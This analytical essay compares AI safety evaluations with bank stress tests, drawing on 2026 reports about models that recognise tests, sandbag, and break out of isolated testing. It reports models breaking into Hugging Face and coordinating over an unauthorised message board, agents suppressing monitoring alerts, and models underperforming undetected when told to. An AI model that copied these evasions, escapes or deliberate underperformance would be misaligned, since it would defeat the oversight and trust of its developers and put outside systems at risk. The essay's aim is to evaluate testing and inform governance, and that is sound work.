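$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 3\%$ and $n = 100$, this is about 5%. A tester who sees no successes in 100 attempts can therefore rule out a success rate of 3% or more with about 95% confidence, but only for the prompts and tools used. With GPT-4 Turbo, more attempts using the first method would have made the estimate of 5% more precise but also more misleading.

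That result is from 2024, and the gap may have narrowed since. The paper suggests that future systems could need less help from scaffolding if developers train them to carry out long tasks, though it calls this very uncertain. Newer work shows that small choices in testing still affect results. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, and found that questions that worked very well on one model could leave another close to guessing. The researchers now choose the best questions for each model separately, and a single fixed set would have understated how well some models can tell the difference.

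Testers have a partial answer when the danger is misuse by people, because they only need to get more out of a system than an attacker could, not find everything it could ever do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts that this is possible in principle, especially if testers can use versions of a system that attackers can't get, such as one without safety training or one with extra training on the dangerous task. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of Sol, presumably one with fewer built-in refusals. Similarly, bank supervisors test against a recession worse than the one they expect.

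The advantage disappears if someone steals the system, or if the developer publishes it for anyone to download and modify. According to the paper, testers are also unlikely to match a government with its own specialists. So if a skilled team fails to get dangerous help from a system, that is fair evidence that amateurs would fail too, but weak evidence that a well-funded state would. The paper's claim that such failures are not strong evidence is too sweeping when applied to amateurs. It is more convincing about AI systems that might act on their own against their developers' wishes, because such a system could use abilities that no human tester had found.

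A capability result can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Someone outside the developer can make the model more dangerous by writing better scaffolding for it, and the developer may not hear about it. By contrast, when a bank becomes riskier by making riskier loans, those loans appear in its next accounts.

Developers try to allow for such surprises by looking for precursor capabilities, milder skills that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If a system lacks the precursors, they assume that somewhat larger systems are safe too. The precursors are meant to provide a margin like the one between a bank's capital and its required minimum. A bank with a capital ratio of 8.5% and a minimum of 4.5% has a margin of four percentage points, but nobody has measured the distance between a precursor and the capability it is supposed to precede. Developers would get no warning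 if both appeared in the same new model.

### Training towards a test, and recognising one

Bank managers gamed the Federal Reserve's test with macro hedges that would pay out in the test's scenario but probably not in a real recession. An AI developer could do something similar by training a system towards a test. On most tests the developer wants a high score, so it might train the system on similar questions. Because it wants a low score on a dangerous capability test, it could teach the system to refuse the test's questions, even though a user who phrased the request differently could still get the same knowledge. It could also make little effort to elicit the capability.

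One protection is to keep part of a test out of training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's newest flagship model, describes a test of whether Astra refuses disguised dangerous requests. Half of the requests came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A system that had only learned to refuse familiar attacks would do worse on that half. OpenAI designed both halves, so the test checks for overtraining more than it provides independent scrutiny of the company.

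The other kind of gaming needs no bad intentions from the developer, because AI systems can often recognise a test. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, of which 413 came from tests and the rest from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every record, such as whether it looked like part of a benchmark, and used the share of "test" answers as the record's score $s$. They then calculated

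$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

This is the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's newest models each scored higher than the same company's older ones, with Google's rising from 0.76 to 0.87.

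These figures measure how well the models can recognize a test when asked directly. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound because a model that can do this may never consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. But the models might also have answered dishonestly, and nobody has checked whether they did.

The scores also depend on method. Every model that judged the records rated those written by Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use, and the writer's identity explained about 11% of the variation in scores on real records. Li and colleagues warn that such biases can be larger than the differences between the models being compared. Their real records also came from public collections, which may not resemble an AI company's traffic. The finding that models do much better than guessing is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the models.

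Unprompted recognition is closer to what happens in a real evaluation. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 at the same setting for reasoning length. At the highest setting, Astra's rate rose to 50.6%. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 expresses awareness of being tested significantly more often than the company's earlier models did.

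Apollo had three days to test Astra, and had access to its reasoning for only two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, partly because of these limits and partly because of Astra's awareness of being tested. The 2009 bank test, by comparison, took about two months.

Apollo was looking for bad behaviour, which a system might hide by behaving well when it thinks someone is watching. To mislead testers in a capability test, the system would have to do worse than it can. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could underperform in tests without being detected when testers told it to. This makes a low score harder to trust, although it does not show that Astra has ever underperformed on its own initiative.

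OpenAI also has some evidence that recognizing a test made little difference to one result. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of its coding tool and had Astra and Sol each redo the last step in a simulated workspace. Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting stored data without permission, than Sol did. But Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a test more often, in 9.6% of cases compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every case in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still took about 57% fewer such actions. If Astra had behaved better mainly because it noticed the tests, the gap should have shrunk.

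The comparison can't rule out that a model recognises a test without saying so. Li and colleagues describe the awareness found in written reasoning as a lower bound, because some models almost never mention being tested but may still recognise it.

OpenAI suggests that if a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored during a test, the test should be treated like a contaminated one, which the model has already seen in training. That is sensible, but discarding the affected attempts, the obvious remedy, could remove almost half of the sample in Apollo's tests. The remaining attempts might also be unrepresentative. METR had a similar problem when excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed the most informative tasks.

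Banking has no equivalent of an AI system that recognises it is being tested. A bank's managers can buy a hedge or sell assets before the accounts close, but a mortgage does not become less likely to default because the Federal Reserve is testing the bank. Supervisors with accurate data on the loans therefore don't have to check whether the loans behave differently during a test.

Hiding the details of tests from developers, as Barnard recommended, makes it harder for them to train towards a test, but the system has to read the test to take it and may then recognise it as a test. A developer's honesty is also less of a safeguard than a bank's. A bank that wants an accurate result can supply accurate data and leave its portfolio alone, while a developer with the same aim may still get a misleading result.

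AI testers have one advantage over bank supervisors. They can run the same system thousands of times, change a single sentence in its instructions, and compare how it behaves. A supervisor can't rerun a bank's last five years to see how its managers would have behaved without the test.

### A trial that could be wrong in both directions

A false pass is the more dangerous error, but a test can also raise a false alarm. AI models now outperform experts on some written biology tests, which has led to fears that they could help a novice make a virus. Written tests can't show whether a novice with a model's help would succeed in a laboratory.

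Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

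The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
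| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

(Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events.) So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

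Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The study also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people in the AI group than in the other group reached 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

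Models with excellent scores on written tests gave novices little practical help. Participants struggled to get correct genetic sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Someone worried about false alarms can argue from this that the written tests exaggerated the danger from novices.

But the trial could also be falsely reassuring. The models dated from mid-2025. The participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although looking at cells is a large part of the work. A determined person with more practice and a newer model might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. However, they left out the difficulty of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make the real task harder for everyone.

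The written tests and the trial support different conclusions, and neither is enough to establish which is closer to the truth. The trial is a much better measure of how unpractised novices perform with mid-2025 models, but its laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper didn't appear until the following February. The Federal Reserve also publishes its stress test about six months after the date of the bank accounts it uses, but a large bank usually changes much less in six months than the leading AI models do.

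GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score resembles a false pass, since a better method later revealed an ability that the original test had missed. But a low score on one benchmark is not a decision that a system is safe. Proving a false pass requires evidence that a system already had the dangerous capability when it passed. For Dexia, the evidence that its stress test had been wrong came when the bank collapsed three months later. An AI system doesn't collapse when a test has underestimated it, and a person who misuses it has reason to hide it. The number of known false passes in AI is therefore a poor guide to the actual number.

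### No recession to check the results against

A real downturn eventually shows how accurate a bank supervisor's model was, as the housing bust did for OFHEO's. Such checks are rare and sometimes ambiguous, as in 2020, when public support prevented many defaults. But loans also default in ordinary years, so supervisors can regularly make smaller checks.

A recession can show whether a bank stress test was accurate, but testers can't wait for a comparable event to check their results on the gravest AI risks. A biological attack would show that someone had obtained dangerous help, but far too late to prevent the harm, and years without an attack would show little because such attacks are rare with or without AI.

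The biology trial is a modest substitute because it checked predictions against an experiment. The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate. They overestimated how well novices in both groups would do, and the main outcome showed no benefit from AI, although the pooled estimate does not rule out a doubling for a typical task. This is a useful warning about expert judgement of AI risks, but it is a single check on one set of tasks and one generation of models.

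Cyberattacks could provide more regular evidence, because they happen constantly. Investigators could compare test results for an AI system with what attackers achieve using it. But they would often be unable to tell which system an attacker had used or how much it had helped, so the comparison would be less reliable than checking a bank's projected mortgage losses against its accounts.

### Tests that do damage

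A bank stress test estimates how banks would fare under hypothetical conditions, such as the Federal Reserve's assumption of 10% unemployment. The main direct danger is that publishing a bad result might start a run. But an AI capability test can cause harm while it is running, because testers give the system tools and a task that may involve attacking something.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills when they got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*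 (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, or separately running AI workers, used a shared, unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack over several days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

There were other such cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute based a later test on recent cases in which AI models had attacked real open-source software projects. It also noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their assigned task.

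The models in the Hugging Face incident were running with reduced safeguards. Testers have good reason to reduce them, because they learn little about how well a system can attack if it refuses to try, but doing so also makes an escape more dangerous. A bank supervisor can make a test more demanding by using a deeper hypothetical recession, which puts no one at risk, whereas an AI tester who wants to know the most a system can do has to rely more heavily on the system's isolation.

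Unlike ordinary capability tests, the incident did provide evidence from real defences. Hugging Face had not built its systems as a test, so the breach showed that the models could break into systems outside an artificial exercise.

The safer option is to simulate everything. When the UK institute tested Astra, other AI models generated the responses of the computers Astra seemed to be attacking, so no outside organisation could come to harm. OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that Astra attacked software suppliers outside its assigned task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

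But Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its behavior and is running further experiments to find out. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it has correctly worked out that they are fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones. If it sometimes mistakes real systems for fake ones, a simulation could be a fair guide to a real danger. Replacing real computers with simulated ones protects outsiders but gives the system more clues that it is in a test.

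## What a bad test result obliges AI developers to do

Even a flawed stress test can improve a bank's conduct, because the bank's capital requirement usually rises when the Federal Reserve projects larger losses, whether or not its managers accept the projection. AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what a bad result requires of them. In policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, they promise stronger safeguards once a system reaches a capability threshold. Outsiders also test some systems, but OpenAI describes their work as a supplement to the evaluations under its own framework.

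| | Federal Reserve's stress test | OpenAI's framework | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test? | The Federal Reserve, after public comment | OpenAI, which also uses public benchmarks | Anthropic |
| Who runs it? | The Federal Reserve, with data from the bank | OpenAI, with some outside testing | Anthropic, with some outside review |
| Who sets the threshold? | International rules set the minimum, and the Federal Reserve sets the buffer formula | OpenAI | Anthropic |
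| What follows automatically? | A buffer set by formula, and limits on payouts if capital falls below the requirement | Stronger safeguards, but OpenAI judges what is enough | Stronger security and monitoring, but Anthropic judges what is enough |
| Who can waive it? | The Federal Reserve's governors, by vote | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The Federal Reserve can soften the consequences of a bad result too, as it did when it froze banks' capital buffers in 2026. But one governor dissented publicly, and the banks had no vote. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether their own test results are bad and what to do about them, even though a bad result would hurt the company.

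### How OpenAI handled Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) counts a system's capability as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

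OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and some expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limited network access. It also began monitoring Astra for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

When a test can't give an upper bound on a model's capabilities, it is sensible for the developer to act whenever it can't rule out the danger. Weak testing then works against the developer, whereas it would favour a developer that acted only once a test proved the danger.

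OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a system can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws. The paper also reports that, in expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

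OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, the first of its models at that level, and released it two days later. The designation is probably right, because a positive test result is stronger evidence than a negative one. A working attack proves that the system can produce one.

Whether OpenAI responded adequately is harder to judge. Its framework required stronger safeguards during development and before release, but did not require OpenAI to keep the model off the market. OpenAI judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough to release it. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.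 The test result did delay the release and annoy customers, but OpenAI still released the model only 27 days after the first warning.

In OpenAI's tests with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The share that got through therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be

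$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

This is too pessimistic about the whole system, because attempts aren't independent and OpenAI has other software that watches for misuse. But it shows how much the system depends on that other software.

A bank that has to raise equity can show in its accounts that it has done so. OpenAI showed that its safeguards were adequate mainly by running more tests, which have some of the same weaknesses as the capability tests. In one, OpenAI gave models including Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks and left decoy targets nearby to see whether they would attack systems outside the task. Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but Astra also recognises tests more often than earlier models do, so it may have avoided the decoys because it recognised this one.

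### Decisions that no capability threshold required

Some of OpenAI's most costly decisions that summer and autumn had causes other than test results. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, and in response it paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted the biggest on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

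In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. These were alignment tests, which measure what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

OpenAI put Astra on sale within a month of the model crossing the company's highest capability threshold, but held back its successor because of how it behaved. Treating bad behaviour as more serious than dangerous capability is defensible. Safeguards can make a dangerous ability tolerable, but a system that ignores its limits may also work around the safeguards. Holding back the successor is good evidence that a test result can change what OpenAI does. It is weaker evidence that capability thresholds can, because the decision rested on OpenAI's judgement about behaviour. Different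 managers, or the same ones with less money, might have released the model.

### Anthropic's narrower pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, narrowed that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

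Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may be less safe as a result. It also said that evaluations often can't determine whether a system has crossed a threshold, which makes it hard to persuade anyone else to slow down.

Critics can reply that the pledge now lapses in a close race, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes him. If a few months is not a significant lead, the condition for pausing will seldom be met. The blogger Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competitors may copy Anthropic's safety practices,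 which he thinks inadequate, but that its presence in the race also pushes them to go faster.

No company can solve Anthropic's problem alone. A bank that chooses to hold extra capital may likewise lose business to one that doesn't. The Federal Reserve reduces this risk by imposing its requirements on all large banks.

### A threshold of two, and a result of 1.97

The new policy still has thresholds. The one that mattered most in 2026 concerns the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic would reach it when AI sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains, the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

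The policy also relies on published risk reports, which outsiders sometimes review. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Part of the evidence was a survey on model use, but METR thought its sample and questions were too weak to show much about the overall risk.

The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but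 said the models might already have crossed the threshold.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Its best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, which is still below the threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. METR's range is too wide to show which view is right.

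A graded requirement would make small differences in judgement less important. When a bank's projected losses rise slightly, its buffer also rises slightly, provided the buffer is above its floor, so nobody needs to know whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.03. With a single threshold, a difference that small can decide whether the whole obligation applies, which gives the company a reason to round down.

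On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. In the safety document for its newest model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, and declaring a threshold early is the cautious choice. The declaration came five days after METR published its findings, but the timing doesn't prove that METR's work caused it. Anthropic had already warned in the earlier version of the prospectus that it might meet the threshold imminently.

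On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also put new frontier releases on hold until it became better at detecting misuse. He said no incident had triggered the training delay, and the policy doesn't appear to have required it. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had narrowed its pledge, giving itself more freedom not to slow down. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so Anthropic was slowing down while a competitor kept releasing models, which is the situation it had described when it narrowed the pledge.

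### The law in December 2026

The European Union comes closest to attaching a legal consequence to a capability test result. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations, so the size of the training run triggers these duties, not a test result. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds serious and well-founded cause for concern, ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

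These are real powers, but they don't work like the buffer formula, because an official has to decide that the concern is serious enough and can expect the developer to dispute it. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further. Developers that sign it promise to define risk levels in advance and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, though they write the definitions themselves.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they break it. This makes developers' own thresholds partly enforceable. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, since they can be penalised for breaking their framework but not for writing a loose one. They can also change the framework, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons.

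On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under older laws over the Hugging Face break-in. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition by failing to secure and monitor its testing. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

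The suit concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not what the tests showed. If it succeeds, developers will have a stronger reason to isolate their models during testing, but they could also respond by testing less. The state also argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, so a win might make other developers more careful about what they promise.

On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord in which they agreed to stronger internal controls and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that critics compare letting AI companies write their own rules to asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

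The prospectus may matter more than the accord. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can owe them money, so Anthropic had a legal reason to describe its threshold accurately, which it didn't have when it only published a policy. Mehta pointed out that investors put pressure on weak banks but not on risky AI developers. A public listing could begin to change that. But investors will care about costs to the company, and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

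### What became of the September pledges

Amodei had promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, and cited the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last objection is the strongest, because a bank can't tell its examiners to leave, and their agency can limit the bank's payouts.

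Anthropic began giving METR access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators can see sensitive information that the company won't publish, and then report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

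Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. This is close to Barnard's worry about credit rating agencies.

METR's November study shows how much redactions can matter, although it began before the new arrangement. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would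 give other developers a roadmap, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is fair, and bank supervisors also keep most of what they see confidential. But supervisors can still act on evidence they can't publish, whereas METR's main power is to persuade readers, who now have to trust its account of evidence they can't see.

OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord.

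The access is narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

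Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms don't meet the pledge. He seems right, because Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is useful, and far more than the three days it had with Astra.

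Most of OpenAI's outside assessments concern alignment and monitoring, so they will add little knowledge of dangerous capabilities. They could still show whether the company's safeguards work. None of the evaluators at either company can delay a release.

### What could play the part of capital

Dexia, Silicon Valley Bank and the others show that a stress test can miss the danger that matters. Capital is valuable partly because it still helps in such cases. Equity of 120 absorbs a loss of 60 whether the loss comes from mortgages, fraud or a war that no scenario included, because every loss reduces the same pool of money. AI harms have no common unit like money, so a protection against one may do nothing about another.

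Developers usually respond to a bad result with safeguards, most of which target a specific capability. A filter for hacking requests doesn't block questions about biological viruses, and if the test missed a capability, the developer probably built no filter for it. Monitoring a model for unauthorised actions is more general, because it may catch problems that nobody predicted. But it covers the model's own misbehaviour better than misuse by customers, and it can fail. According to California's complaint, OpenAI found that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts.

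**Security** protects against more of what a test can miss. Preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, keeps thieves from using any of its abilities, including those nobody has discovered. Isolating the model during testing has a similar advantage, but if testers have underestimated the model's hacking skill, they have probably underestimated its ability to escape as well. The isolation then fails along with the test, much as SVB's real capital shrank when interest rates rose, an untested risk. Neither measure protects against customers who use the model with permission.

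**Delayed release** keeps all of a model's abilities from outsiders, including those the first tests missed, and gives testers time to find them. Anthropic now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. As an invented example, if each further week of study had a 5% chance of revealing a dangerous ability that the first tests missed, a 14-day wait would catch it about 10% of the time and a 90-day wait about 48%. A short wait therefore helps much only if testers learn quickly. A delay also does little to reduce risks inside the company unless it restricts internal use, as Anthropic's partly does.

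Delay puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A legal requirement would apply to competitors too, at least within one country. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. He also argues that such rules would favour the companies that can afford lawyers. An agency could be badly run, but a fixed waiting period would leave officials less discretion than a power to approve each model.

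**Insurance** is the closest financial analogue to capital. If the policy has no relevant exclusion, the insurer pays whether or not a test predicted the cause. Suppose a developer and its insurer think there is a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $10 billion. A fair annual premium is $100 million. If the true chance is 5%, the insurer should have charged $500 million, but it still owes the victims $10 billion after an accident.

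However, insurance compensates people after the harm, and money can't undo a pandemic. The largest losses could also exceed what any insurer could pay. A bank's capital is limited too, but losses within that limit don't make the bank fail. Insurance would make a developer safer mainly if insurers inspected its work and charged more for carelessness. They would then need to measure the risk, which brings back the problem of unreliable tests.

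Security and delay therefore come closest to doing what capital does when a test has missed something, but each covers only some of the ways harm could happen, and only if the developer applies it before a test finds a danger. US capital rules similarly require every bank in the test to hold a buffer of at least 2.5%, however good its result. Anthropic's 14-day wait also applies to any new model that advances the frontier, whatever the tests show. A regulator could require a minimum level of security and a minimum waiting period for all such models, and use test results only to decide how much more to demand.

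## When relying on an imperfect test is better than not testing

If safeguards never fall below a fixed minimum, a misleadingly good test result can do only limited harm. Most tests are used less cautiously, because a pass usually lets someone reduce precautions. Whether a test that misses some dangers is better than no test depends on how many it misses and how much people reduce their precautions after a pass.

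### What a pass is worth

Suppose developers build 100 AI systems, 10 of which are dangerous. A test flags 6 of the dangerous systems and 9 of the 90 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Safe | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Before the test, each of the 100 systems had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Of the 85 that pass, 4 are dangerous, so a pass lowers the chance to 4.7%. Of the 15 it flags, 6 are dangerous, so a flag raises the chance to 40%. The test is therefore informative, even though it misses 4 dangerous systems and most of its alarms are false.

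A developer could truthfully say that 95% of the systems that passed were safe, but a test that passed every system would score 90% on that measure, because 90% of the systems were safe to begin with. The share of dangerous systems that the test catches is more useful, but it is harder to learn for real AI tests because false passes are seldom discovered.

### False comfort

Suppose there are 10 dangerous systems, and each does one unit of harm if nobody tests it. Testing catches 6 of them and prevents all their harm. But people take fewer precautions with a system that has passed, which multiplies the harm from each of the 4 missed systems by $k$. Total harm with testing is then $4k$, which exceeds the 10 units of harm without testing when $k$ is above 2.5.

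More generally, if the test catches a share $c$ of the dangerous systems, testing is worse than not testing when

$$(1-c)\,k > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad k > \frac{1}{1-c}$$

The number of dangerous systems doesn't affect this limit. The formula omits the harm from false alarms, which would lower the limit. It also omits the benefits of relaxing, such as cheaper and faster use of the systems that pass.

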